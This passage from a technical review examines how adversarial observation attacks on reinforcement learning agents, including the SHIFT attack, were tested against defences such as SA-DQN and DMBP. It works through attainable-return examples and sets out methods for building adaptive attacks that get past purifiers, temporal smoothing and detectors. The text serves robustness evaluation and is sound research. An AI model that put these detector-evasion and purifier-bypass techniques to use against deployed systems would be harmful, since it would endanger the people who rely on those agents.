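|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast and brightness | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
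| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Norm-bounded training did not protect these agents from most of the edits. But this table does not support Korkmaz's further conclusion that norm-trained agents are less robust than plain ones. Most impacts are too close to 1 to rank the agents, and the largest differences favour SA-DDQN. Blurring the screen in BankHeist ruined the plain agent's game but had almost no effect on SA-DDQN. However, Korkmaz reused the settings from the tests on plain agents, and edits chosen for the defended agents might have hurt SA-DDQN more.

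The better evidence comes from a second experiment that varied the strength of the edits. With brightness increases between 3.1 and 20, the norm-trained policy collapsed, while the plain one was hardly affected. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as the size of the other settings suggests, the smallest of these increases is an L-infinity change of just over 3/255, not far outside the usual training budget of 1/255. In this range, norm-bounded training seems to have made the policy more fragile under a very ordinary change. Testing several independently trained agents of each kind over the same range would show whether the result is general.

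Korkmaz (2024), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe*, extended the criticism by computing perturbations on a plain agent and applying them to SA-DDQN. Their impact was 1.0 in Pong, 0.758 in BankHeist and 0.397 in RoadRunner. Perturbations computed in a different game also worked, with impacts from 0.241 to 0.659, whereas the impact of random noise never exceeded 0.061. The attacker therefore needed no access to the defended policy. Korkmaz does not give the size of these perturbations alongside the results, and only perturbations within the norm bound that SA-DDQN promises to withstand would show that the defence had failed.

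Sun and colleagues repeated four of the edits and added DMBP to the comparison. The table gives returns.

| Edit | Pong: plain DQN | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: DMBP | Freeway: plain DQN | Freeway: SA-DQN | Freeway: DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast and brightness | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
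| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

DMBP had the highest return in all eight tests, although its purifier was trained only on clean frames. SA-DQN scored 11 points under the brightness edit in Pong, far better than the complete collapse that Korkmaz found, probably because the settings differed. The claim that SA-DQN fails under brightness changes is too vague to be useful unless the researcher also states how strong the changes were.

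To handle larger edits in Pong, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned DMBP's diffusion model on randomly rotated or shifted frames. The agent then scored 20 under a three-degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other. Korkmaz had used the same settings in Pong. Sun and colleagues do not report DMBP's scores under these edits before the fine-tuning, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also give no result for the fine-tuned version against SHIFT.

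### Were the defended agents good versions of the defences?

Sun and colleagues' tables for DQN agents give a return without an attack only for the plain DQN. (The table on attack frequency has a "no attack" column for DMBP, but its figures are identical to the plain DQN's.) A low score under attack might therefore mean that the defence failed, or that the defended agent played badly even without an attack. The second explanation is plausible, because Sun and Zheng found that SA-DQN averaged 20.8 in a simple navigation task without an attacker, while the plain DQN averaged 156.5.

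In AirSim, this gap in the results could make norm-bounded training look harmful when the agents had simply learned to drive less well. In Freeway, it could make a defence look weaker than it was. Sun and Zheng's clean Freeway scores were 34 for the plain DQN and 30 for SA-DQN. If the agents in the SHIFT experiments were similar, SHIFT-O cut the plain DQN's return by about 96% and SA-DQN's by about 35%. SA-DQN's loss would seem to be 43% if it were measured against the plain DQN's clean score instead.

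The effect can also go the other way. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), which introduced PA-AD, used the agents that the designers of SA-DQN had released. It lists a clean score of 1,237 in BankHeist for an SA-DQN agent, nearly twice the 680 that the SHIFT paper lists for plain DQN. Papers could remove most of this uncertainty by using released agents where they exist and reporting a clean score for every agent.

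DMBP needs a separate check because Sun and colleagues used it for a purpose its designers did not intend. Yang and Xu (2024) built it for small to medium noise and for agents whose input is a list of numbers, such as a robot's joint positions. It cleans each reading 50 times in parallel and averages the results.

A version of the defence for images has to predict thousands of pixels, and a poor adaptation would exaggerate SHIFT's success. The results for PGD and the small image edits suggest that the adaptation was reasonably good, at least in Pong.

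*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), which uses DMBP as a baseline, notes that the user must set DMBP's number of diffusion steps by hand for each type and scale of noise. It reports DMBP's best result from a range of values. Sun and colleagues list the settings of their attack in detail, but not the number of diffusion steps DMBP used against it. Too few steps could leave a false frame almost unchanged, and too many could remove real details. A fair control would try several values on practice episodes and fix the best one before the final test.

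None of the defences had trained on frames from SHIFT, Sun and colleagues' own attack, but they did train the purifier DMBP on rotated and shifted frames like those in Korkmaz's attacks. This makes SHIFT look harder to resist by comparison. A matching experiment would fine-tune DMBP on pairs of SHIFT frames and true frames, then run SHIFT again with full knowledge of the fine-tuned version.

Sun and Zheng had also suggested combining a purifier with a record of which true states remain possible, to defend against attacks that change the meaning of a frame. In their navigation task, where the attacker could misreport the agent's position, an agent that kept such a record scored 176 under the stronger PGD attack, while a plain DQN scored −53. The SHIFT experiments do not appear to include the combined defence, so they provide little evidence of how well it would work.

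### How strong was SHIFT allowed to be?

SHIFT guides each frame towards one that misleads the victim, with a strength $\Gamma$ that Sun and colleagues set by hand for each environment. In three environments, the value also depended on the defence.

| Environment | Plain DQN, DP-DQN and DMBP | SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.5 | 2 |
| Freeway | 6 | 4.5 |
| Doom | 4.5 | 2.5 |
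| BankHeist | 4 | 4 |
| RoadRunner | 6 | 6 |
| AirSim | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An attacker who knows the defence may reasonably choose a different strength for each one, but this makes the results hard to compare. In Freeway, the plain DQN scored 1.2 at strength 6 and SA-DQN scored 19.4 at strength 4.5. Part of that difference could come from the weaker guidance used against SA-DQN, which would make SA-DQN look more robust than it is. Equal values of $\Gamma$ would not guarantee an equal push either, because $\Gamma$ multiplies a gradient of the Q-values, and one network's Q-values can change much more steeply than another's.

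Sun and colleagues do not explain how they chose the guidance strengths. If they used the same episodes they reported, this would also favour the attack. They varied the strength for SHIFT-O only against the plain DQN, where stronger guidance changed more of the agent's actions and raised the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Repeating this experiment on every defence would give a curve of return against realism for each. One could then compare the defences at equal realism, with the final strength chosen on separate episodes.

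Some of SHIFT's settings appear to have been too weak or badly timed. An attacker who may act at every step can choose to act at only a quarter of them, so a well-optimised attack should do at least as much damage at full frequency. Yet in Freeway, SHIFT-I left the plain DQN with 12.2 points at full frequency and 6.2 at a quarter. For DMBP, the return was 19.2 at full frequency and 13.8 when SHIFT-I attacked at most 15% of the steps. These full-frequency results therefore underestimate what an attacker with SHIFT's tools could do.

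### What does a frequency of 0.25 count?

Between attacks, SHIFT-O shows the agent the true frame, while SHIFT-I keeps generating false frames but without guidance from the Q-values. Comparing the two at the same stated frequency therefore makes SHIFT-I seem to use fewer false frames than it does. In Doom, at a stated frequency of 0.25, the plain DQN scored 55 points under SHIFT-O and −326 under SHIFT-I, but SHIFT-I had shown it far fewer true frames.

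The loss of true frames may cause most of the damage. An agent that sees frames that don't match the real game will play badly even if the frames aren't designed to mislead it. The Freeway results suggest this, since SHIFT-I did more harm there with fewer guided frames. In Doom, however, SA-DQN's return fell from −31 to −337 when the frequency rose from 0.25 to 1.0, so the guidance seems to matter there.

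Running SHIFT-I with the guidance switched off throughout would separate the two effects. A simpler control would replace the agent's observations with a recording of an earlier episode. If the recording did as much harm as SHIFT-I, the harm would probably come more from the agent losing its true observations than from the skill of the attack. Regardless, researchers should count every false frame, guided or not.

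### Who judged whether the frames looked real?

Measuring realism by reconstruction error favours SHIFT, because SHIFT corrects each frame to reduce that error and the other attacks do not. When Sun and colleagues switched the correction off in their own test, the error rose considerably. A frame can also have a low reconstruction error under one autoencoder but contain flaws that another would detect.

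A separately trained autoencoder, preferably with a different design, would provide a fairer test. People could also rate the frames. Giving PGD the same correction step would show whether it could reduce its reconstruction error without becoming ineffective.

SHIFT's realism can also be judged by LPIPS and SSIM, which the attack does not directly optimise. By both measures, SHIFT-O's frames in Freeway were at least as close to the true frames as those from PGD with a budget of 1/255, yet DP-DQN scored 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 30.0 under PGD. SHIFT-O therefore did more damage at similar measured visibility, although changes to small objects hardly affect either measure.

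The detector results are weaker evidence because Sun and colleagues tried only one set of thresholds for each detector and did not report how often either raised a false alarm. One detector raised an alarm after three consecutive changes between frames that were each more than five median absolute deviations above the median for clean episodes. The other, CUSUM, added up small excesses over time, with an allowance of 1.5 at each step and an alarm level of 3.

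Lenient thresholds would favour any subtle attack. The choice of threshold may well have mattered, because both detectors caught MinBest at 1/255 but missed SHIFT-O, although the average change between frames was almost the same (0.88 and 0.89 thousandths). Plotting the detection rate at every false-alarm rate would show whether it did.

The classifier DIRE flagged fewer than 5% of SHIFT frames, but Sun and colleagues do not report what share of real frames it flagged. If that share was about the same, DIRE could not tell SHIFT frames from real ones. If it flagged almost no real frames, a few alarms over a long episode might be enough to expose the attack.

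The attack was not optimised to evade any of these three detectors, so one that was might do better. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen set a useful example in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* by testing their detector against perturbations optimised to get past it. Their detector looks for suspicious observations by examining the curvature of the policy's loss around them. A complete test of SHIFT would include a detector trained on SHIFT frames and a version of SHIFT adjusted to fool that detector.

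### Did the attackers have equal knowledge and computing time?

SHIFT and PGD both use the victim's policy and Q-values, whereas Korkmaz's edits use neither. When SHIFT-O does more damage than a rotation, this access may explain part of the difference. A fairer comparison would use an attack that picks, at each step, the small rotation or shift that leads the agent to the action with the lowest Q-value. If this attack matched SHIFT-O, most of SHIFT-O's advantage would be due to its access to the victim rather than its realistic images.

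SHIFT also uses more computing time. It spends about ten times as long on each frame as PGD does with ten iterations, and its two networks must also be trained for each environment. In the same time per frame, PGD could run about 100 iterations, or try ten starting points and keep the best result. Extra iterations might not help PGD much if small changes cannot fool a purifier, but that can only be settled by running them. It matters at least as much whether Sun and colleagues adapted PGD to attack the purifier and the policy together.

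No single measure puts the strength of a rotation, a noisy frame and an invented frame on the same scale. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative based on return instead of pixels. During training, they adjust the strength of an attack so that the agent can still close a chosen fraction of the gap between its worst-case return and its normal return. If an agent normally scores 30 and scores 10 in the worst case, an attack set to a fraction of one half would leave it able to score 20.

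An evaluator could adjust PGD and SHIFT to the same fraction and compare how much return each defence kept. This would be hard to do accurately because Schott and colleagues have to estimate the achievable return with a trained network, and an error in that estimate would make one attack stronger than the other. For SHIFT, the evaluator would also have to consider false frames that hide the information the agent needs, because even a perfect policy might earn little return when shown them.

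## How much reward could any defence have kept?

Suppose an attacker erases a pedestrian from a camera frame, leaving exactly the image the camera would have recorded at an empty crossing. A policy that receives only this frame has to respond the same way whether or not the pedestrian is there. If it should brake for the pedestrian and drive on when the crossing is empty, any such policy loses some return in at least one of the two situations, so that loss is not evidence against the defence. Sun and colleagues accept part of this point when they write that perturbations perfectly aligned with the history are hard to detect without the true state. A fair test therefore needs an estimate of the attainable return, the highest return that any policy could guarantee against a given class of attackers.

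### A worked example at a crossing

The numbers in this example are invented. A car reaches a crossing at every step. A pedestrian is on it in 10% of steps, independently of earlier steps. Driving on earns 1 if the crossing is clear and −20 if it is not, and braking earns 0. The car does not learn its reward while running.

A car that trusts its camera drives on when the crossing looks clear and brakes otherwise. Without an attacker, it earns 0.9 per step on average. If the attacker may swap every observation, the car brakes at every clear crossing and drives on whenever there is a pedestrian. It earns 0.1 × (−20) = −2 per step, the lowest possible average.

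A car that always brakes earns 0 whatever the camera shows, and no policy can guarantee more. If an attacker shows an empty crossing at every step, the pictures contain no information, so the car drives on in the same fraction $f$ of steps whether or not anyone is there. It earns $f(0.9-2)=-1.1f$, which is never above 0, so the attainable return is 0. The trusting car lost 2.9 in total. Always braking would have avoided 2 of that, but the other 0.9 was unavoidable.

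| What the attacker may do | Trusting the camera | Always braking | Attainable return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Swap any observation | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Erase pedestrians, but not add them | −1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap observations when a 25% chance allows it | 0.175 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Swap observations at 25% of steps of its choice | −1.25 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows differ a lot, although a paper could describe both as an attack frequency of 0.25. If each step has an independent 25% chance of being open to attack, the trusting car earns 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.175. The attack removes 81% of the return, and no defence could have prevented any of that loss, because 0.175 is the best any policy can do against an attacker who swaps whenever possible. The pictures are still right often enough that the car should drive when it sees a clear crossing and brake when it sees a pedestrian.

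An attacker who chooses which steps to attack will hide the pedestrians first. Hiding all of them takes 10% of the steps, and the attacker uses the other 15% to show pedestrians who are not there. The trusting car then earns 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. Hiding pedestrians in only 4.5% of steps is enough to cancel everything the car earns at clear crossings. In SHIFT's limited attacks, the attacker also chooses the steps.

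The attainable return also depends on the agent's sensors. Suppose the car has a radar that the attacker cannot reach. The radar detects 90% of pedestrians and gives a false alarm at 10% of clear crossings. A car that ignores the camera and stops whenever the radar signals a pedestrian earns 0.81 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.61, whatever the attacker does to the camera image. Comparing defences with different sensors therefore mixes the quality of the policy with the quality of its information.

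### Why the starting state matters

In the state-adversarial Markov decision process, the formal model that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, the attainable return is

$$V^*(b)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;V(b;\pi,\nu).$$

Here $b$ gives the probability of each starting state, $\nu$ runs over the permitted attackers and $V$ is the expected return. The policy $\pi$ may be randomised and may depend on all its past observations and actions. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that for every $b$, some policy achieves this maximum if there are finitely many states, actions and observations.

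An example by Zhang and colleagues shows that the best policy can change with $b$. In it, three states form a ring, and the agent can stay where it is or move to the next state. It earns 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step is worth 100. The attacker may report any state as any other.

| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
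|---|---|---|---|
| Best unattacked policy, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Move once, then always stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |

The last four policies ignore their observations, so the attacker cannot lower their reward. Zhang and colleagues used the example to show that a memoryless policy may have to act at random to do well, and that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every starting state. They left open whether memory would solve the problem. Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that it does not, using the same three states. The attacker can always report the same state, so the agent has nothing to remember except its own actions. To earn 100, the agent must leave as its first action if it starts in state 1, and stay if it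 starts in state 2 or 3.

If all three starting states are equally likely, the attainable return is 66.7. Against an attacker who always reports the same state, the agent remains equally likely to be in each of the three states, whatever it does, so staying earns an average of two-thirds of a point per step and moving earns one-third. An evaluator who expected 100 would blame the defence for losing 33.3 points that no policy could have guaranteed.

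### What memory adds

Memory doesn't help at the invented crossing because the steps are independent. On a real road, a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago is still nearby. If SHIFT-O erases that pedestrian, a car that remembers the earlier frame can still brake, so a crash does count against a policy without memory. If the attacker has hidden the pedestrian from the start, memory doesn't help because no earlier frame shows them.

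Kaplowitz and colleagues measured the difference on a short stretch of Freeway, with 12 decisions lasting 30 frames each, or about six seconds of play. In the standard game, they found a best sequence of actions that needed no observations, so the attacker was powerless. They therefore started the game in one of two states that the attacker could make look alike. When both sides could use the past, the best guaranteed return was 0.817, compared with 0.857 without an attacker. When neither side had a memory, it was about 0.759. Memory on both sides therefore removed about 60% of the loss to a memoryless attacker in this case.

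Giving both sides memory can also lower the agent's value, because an attacker with memory can tailor its lies to what the agent has already done. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues built, the agent's value was 0.25 when neither side had memory and 0 when both did.

Sometimes a good policy can avoid the whole loss. McMahan and colleagues tested an agent on a 10 by 10 grid with lava, where the attacker could falsify observations only in two unmonitored areas. The ordinary best policy earned a reward of 3 without an attack and −100 under the best observation attack. A policy that took an equally short path between the two areas still earned 3 under attack. The whole loss therefore counts against the ordinary policy, whereas part of the loss at the invented crossing was unavoidable.

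Working out which case applies is hard in general. McMahan and colleagues prove that even an approximately optimal defence against observation attacks is NP-hard to compute, so no known method stays fast on all large problems. The exact solver by Kaplowitz and colleagues took 1.5 seconds on random games with six steps, 52 seconds with eight and 2,200 seconds with ten. The six-second stretch of Freeway took only 2 seconds to solve, because many of its states were equivalent and could be merged. The solver could not come close to handling a full Atari game.

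### A cheap lower bound

A policy that ignores its observations is immune to observation attacks, so its return in an ordinary game is a lower bound on the return attainable under attack. For Freeway, this bound is about 21 points, the score Sun and Zheng reported for always moving forward.

Under SHIFT-I at full frequency, DP-DQN scored 10.6, which is a real weakness because an agent with no screen would have scored at least ten points more. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN stayed close to the bound of 21. An unattacked DQN earns 34, and it is not clear whether a policy could have kept any of the 13 points between 21 and 34. The bound is much less helpful in Pong, where a paddle that ignores the ball will lose almost every point.

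### Attacks that leave reward within reach

Instead of measuring the attainable return after an attack, an experimenter can limit the attack so that enough return stays attainable, as Schott and colleagues do with their reward-preserving attacks. Formally, an attack $\xi$ is $\alpha$-reward-preserving for state $s$ and action $a$ if

$$Q^*_\xi(s,a)\;\ge\;Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big[Q^*(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

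$Q^*$ is the best achievable value without an attack, $Q^*_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable value under the worst permitted attack, and $Q^*_\xi$ the best achievable value under $\xi$. If $\alpha=1$, $Q^*$ must still be achievable under the attack, while if $\alpha=0$, any permitted attack qualifies.

The motivating example is a narrow bridge. Far from the bridge, many nearby states have similar futures, so the attacker can remove almost all the information from an observation and the agent can still recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing almost impossible. If there is another route, the agent learns to take it when attacks near the bridge are strong. If there is none, the attack has to be weak on the bridge or the agent will learn nothing, so a fixed epsilon can't be right both on the bridge and far from it.

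The same idea applies to the average return at the invented crossing. With $\alpha=0.5$, a policy must still be able to earn 0.45. An attacker who erases pedestrians could then hide at most 22.5% of them. One who swaps observations at random could swap them at up to 15.5% of steps, or at 84.5% or more.

The definition allows very frequent swaps because it depends on what a policy adapted to this particular attack could earn. Suppose the attacker swaps every observation. An adapted policy can drive on whenever the camera shows a pedestrian and earn the full 0.9, so the attack is perfectly reward-preserving. A car that treats the observations as accurate still loses 2.9 per step compared with no attack. If the attacker can choose whether to swap, no policy can guarantee more than 0. This lower figure is the attainable return, which assumes that the attacker responds to the policy, whereas reward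 preservation lets the policy respond to the attack.

To estimate these best values for a large neural network, Schott and colleagues keep a copy of the agent that lags behind the one in training, and train a network to predict the copy's return at different attack strengths. In each state, they try 40 strengths and look for the largest that leaves enough of the predicted return. In tests on HalfCheetah, agents trained with $\alpha=0.6$ did best over a wide range of attack strengths, while agents trained at one constant strength were robust mainly at that strength. Each setting had three training runs, and all attacks added noise within an L2 bound.

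If an evaluator used these attacks as a benchmark, the predicted return would depend on the skill of the chosen reference policy as well as the difficulty of the attack, so the evaluator would need to test all defences at attack strengths set with the same reference policy. The method also requires an attack whose strength can be reduced to zero. SHIFT-I doesn't meet this requirement because it still generates new frames when its guidance is off.

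### How classifier benchmarks put attacks on one scale

Work on image classifiers offers a more direct way to compare results across threat models. The scores that Kang and colleagues gave their classifiers compare each one with a specialist, a model trained against the attack in question. The formula for this measure, Unforeseen Attack Robustness, is

$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

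The numerator adds up the accuracy of model $M$ under attack $A$ at six strengths. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy a standard network reached at each strength after training against the same attack.

Suppose there were two attack strengths instead of six, and a model scored 60% and 2% where the specialist scored 80% and 10%. Dividing the sum of the model's scores by the sum of the specialist's gives 62/90, or about 69%. Averaging the two ratios would give 47.5%. Adding before dividing prevents a tiny denominator at the hardest strength from dominating the result, but it also gives little weight to a total failure there.

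The choice of attack strengths also matters. Kang and colleagues found that a model trained against L2 changes seemed to resist a mild warping attack but failed against a strong one, so they chose strengths from a wide range. The range runs from strengths at which a specialist does almost as well as on clean images to strengths at which its accuracy falls below 25% or people can no longer recognise the images reliably.

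Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, use a similar measure called the competitiveness ratio. For a model $h$ and a set $K$ of attacks, the average and worst-case versions are

$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\mathbb E_{P\in K}\left[\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}\right],\qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P\in K}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}.$$

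They estimate $\text{acc}^*(P)$, the best possible accuracy against attack $P$, by training a small network on that attack three times and averaging the results. Their benchmark has nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. Among 16 defended models, the best average score was 67.76 and the best worst-case score was 3.30. Every model was therefore nearly useless against at least one attack, which average scores alone would not have shown.

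By the formula, each score is a percentage of the specialist's accuracy, which makes it easy to misread. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the second figure as 3.3% robustness against the worst attack, but if the specialist got half the images right, the defended model got fewer than 2% right. A score can also exceed 100, because a large network may be more accurate than the small specialist on the specialist's task.

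### What carries over to policies

Returns can be negative, so dividing one return by another can give nonsense. A version for policies could measure both from the lowest possible return:

$$100\times\frac{J(\pi,A)-J_{\min}}{J^*(A)-J_{\min}},$$

where $J(\pi,A)$ is the defended policy's return under attack $A$ and $J^*(A)$ is the return of a policy trained against $A$. This works arithmetically but can flatter a useless policy. At the crossing, with random swaps at 25% of steps, always braking would score 92, because the lowest possible return involves hitting every pedestrian. Printing the two returns side by side avoids the problem.

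A more serious difference is that the attacks in classifier benchmarks leave the correct label unchanged. A person could still name the object, so a specialist's low accuracy mostly reflects the limits of current training. A semantic attack on a policy, however, can remove the information the policy needs. If both the defence and the specialist do badly, the task may have become impossible or the specialist may have been trained poorly. A policy that ignores its observations gives a lower bound on the achievable reward, so a specialist that scores below it has clearly not learned enough.

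The specialist must also be trained against an attack that adapts to it. Adversarial training for classifiers computes new altered images for the current model throughout training. If an experimenter instead recorded how SHIFT misleads one agent and trained a new policy against that fixed pattern, the policy might learn to reverse it, like the car that drives on when it sees a pedestrian. The denominator would then be 0.9 in an environment where no policy can guarantee more than 0. Updating the policy and the attacker in turn, as ATLA does, would avoid this but take more compute. The specialist should also have a memory, because the attainable return allows for policies with memory.

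Even classifiers require considerable computation. Kang and colleagues trained 48 models, and three runs for each of the 180 attacks in MultiRobustBench would mean training 540. Dai and colleagues name running time as a limitation, although they used only the small photographs in CIFAR-10. For SHIFT, drawing the false frames would probably take the most time. At 0.2 seconds per frame, a million attacked training steps would take more than two days on the workstation that Sun and colleagues used. The 30 million steps of fine-tuning in the HalfCheetah experiments would take over two months for one policy in one environment.

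An evaluator who lacks the resources for that could train specialists for one or two environments and use policies that ignore their observations for the rest. An observation-ignoring policy needs only one ordinary training run per environment, with no attacker, and the result is valid for every observation attack.

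## How should an adaptive attack be built, tuned and scored?

The return that a policy keeps in a test is only an upper limit on what it would keep against the best attacker in the same class, so a weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. Evaluators therefore need an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the specific defence and aimed at its weak points.

Work on image classifiers shows how easily a defence's designers can get adaptive attacks wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences and found that seven worked mainly by depriving the attacker of useful gradients. They circumvented six of these completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more defences whose designers had already tried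 adaptive attacks. An attacker therefore has to know the defence and also use that knowledge well.

For a policy, the work could go like this:

1. Write down everything that happens between the true state and the agent's action: purifiers, stored frames, random draws, alarms, and what the agent does after an alarm.
2. Try the attack on an undefended policy. If it does little harm there, it is too weak to test a defence.
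3. Optimise the false observations against the complete chain, not the policy alone.
4. Let the attacker learn from whole episodes, since the most harmful action now may not be the one that costs the most return.
5. Tune the attacker afresh for each defence, with the same search effort for all.
6. Rerun the strongest attackers on new episodes and report the lowest return.

### Attacking the whole chain

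With a purifier $g$ in place, the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid g(\tilde s))$. An adaptive attacker therefore looks for an observation that still misleads the policy after purification. An attacker who computes gradients for $\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)$ instead gets noise that would mislead the policy without the purifier.

The gradient may be useless even then. The RoAd-RL library by Mohan and colleagues includes a defence called feature squeezing, which rounds each reading to 4 bits, or 16 levels. Suppose the levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, about 0.067 apart. A tiny change to a reading usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But 0.49 rounds to 0.467 and 0.51 rounds to 0.533. An attacker who moves the reading from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore changes the policy's input by 0.067, more than three times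 the change made to the reading.

Athalye and colleagues handle such steps by applying the rounding as usual but calculating the gradient as if it left its input unchanged. The same method is a natural first attempt on a diffusion purifier, because the purifier's output should resemble its input. Computing the gradient through every denoising step is more exact but needs more memory. If the defence draws random numbers, as policy smoothing does, the attacker should average the gradient over many draws, because a change that works for one draw may fail for the next.

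An attack on a defence that uses past observations should last for several steps. Temporal smoothing, another defence in RoAd-RL, gives the policy the average of the last three observations. Shifting one observation by $\delta$ moves that average by only $\delta/3$, but if the attacker repeats the shift for three steps, the average moves by the full $\delta$ and the smoothing no longer helps.

Mohan and colleagues found temporal smoothing the most reliable of their defences in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. They scored each agent by its return over a range of attack budgets, divided by its return with no attack or defence. Under PGD, smoothing raised the score of an agent trained with the SAC algorithm from 0.590 to 0.752. But as described, their software computes the attack from the policy and then applies the defence, so the result shows how smoothing fares against attackers who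 don't know about it.

If the defence includes a detector, the attacker's false observations must lower the return without raising the alarm. Sun and colleagues note that their definition of a history-aligned frame could use the agent's actual detector instead of the set of valid states, which would make their condition adaptive.

The agent's response to an alarm can affect both the design of an attack and its score. The detector in RoAd-RL replaces a suspicious observation with the last clean one, so an attacker might trigger it on purpose to keep the agent acting on old information. The detector can also hurt performance even when an attacker isn't trying to trigger it. In LunarLander, a DQN under the three attacks scored between 0.79 and 0.92 without the detector and about −2 with it. An evaluator who never ran the defended agent without an attacker could mistake this drop for a very successful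 attack.

### Are small changes harmless to a purifier?

The argument for SHIFT depends on how well the older attacks used the attacker's knowledge. None of the norm-bounded attacks took DP-DQN below 28.5 points in Freeway. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure of these attacks to how little they change the meaning of an image.

An attacker can do a lot of damage without changing the meaning of a Freeway frame. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, PA-AD cut the return of an undefended DQN from 34 to 9 with an L-infinity budget of 0.0003, less than a tenth of 1/255. That budget is far too small to move a car on the screen. If larger changes do little harm to DP-DQN, the likely reason is its purifier or its cautious policy, so it matters whether the attacks targeted them.

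Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all the deployed defences, but an attack need not use that knowledge. If the older attacks computed their gradients on the policy alone, their failure shows that the purifier removes noise designed for a policy without one, not that changes within the norm bound are harmless. The same caveat applies to the tests in the papers that introduced DMBP and DP-DQN. If SHIFT's guidance leaves out the purifier, a version that included the purifier could do more damage than the published one.

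PGD changed 3.5% of DP-DQN's actions with a budget of 1/255 but 3.2% with a budget of 15/255, which looks suspicious. The larger budget allows every change the smaller one does, so a well-optimised attack should do at least as well with it. In their guide, Carlini and colleagues treat this kind of anomaly as a sign of a faulty attack. However, the purifier may have used more denoising steps against the larger budget, which could also explain the result.

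An evaluator could settle the question by measuring the L2 size of SHIFT-O's changes and giving a norm-bounded attacker the same L2 budget in each frame. That attacker could use SHIFT-O's own frames, so the best norm-bounded attack must be at least as harmful as SHIFT-O. If PGD did much less damage with this budget, the cause would be PGD's search, not the norm bound.

### Attackers that learn from whole episodes

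An attack that picks the most damaging change to each frame separately may miss the most damaging sequence of changes. It might make a walking robot take a slightly poor step every time, when a few well-chosen steps would make it fall over. The attacker needs to plan ahead, and it can learn to do this with reinforcement learning.

SA-RL, the attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the learned attacker from ATLA training, used to test a finished policy. It learns in a Markov decision process of its own, where its action is the false observation $\tilde s$ and the environment moves on from the true state $s$ with probability

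$$\hat P(s'\mid s,\tilde s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

This formula treats the victim as part of the environment. The attacker shows $\tilde s$, the victim responds as usual, and the attacker observes the result.

SA-RL needs no gradients from the victim, so it can treat a purifier, a detector or a random draw as part of the environment. This makes it adaptive without special engineering. Memory complicates this, because the victim's response then depends on its earlier observations as well as on $\tilde s$. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker an LSTM too when attacking LSTM agents.

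Like ATLA, SA-RL performs poorly with images. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, an undefended DQN attacked with SA-RL still scored 20 out of 21 in Pong and 43,615 in RoadRunner, compared with 46,278 in RoadRunner without an attack. After the same number of training steps, PA-AD reduced the Pong and RoadRunner scores to −21 and 0. An evaluator who used only SA-RL might have concluded that an undefended DQN was robust.

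PA-AD, the attacker in PA-ATLA, splits the work between a "director", which learns to choose the target action, and an "actor", which does not learn but searches the ball for an observation that produces it. For a victim that always takes its most probable action, the actor solves

$$\tilde s=\arg\max_{x\in B_\epsilon(s)}\Big[\pi(\hat a\mid x)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a\mid x)\Big],$$

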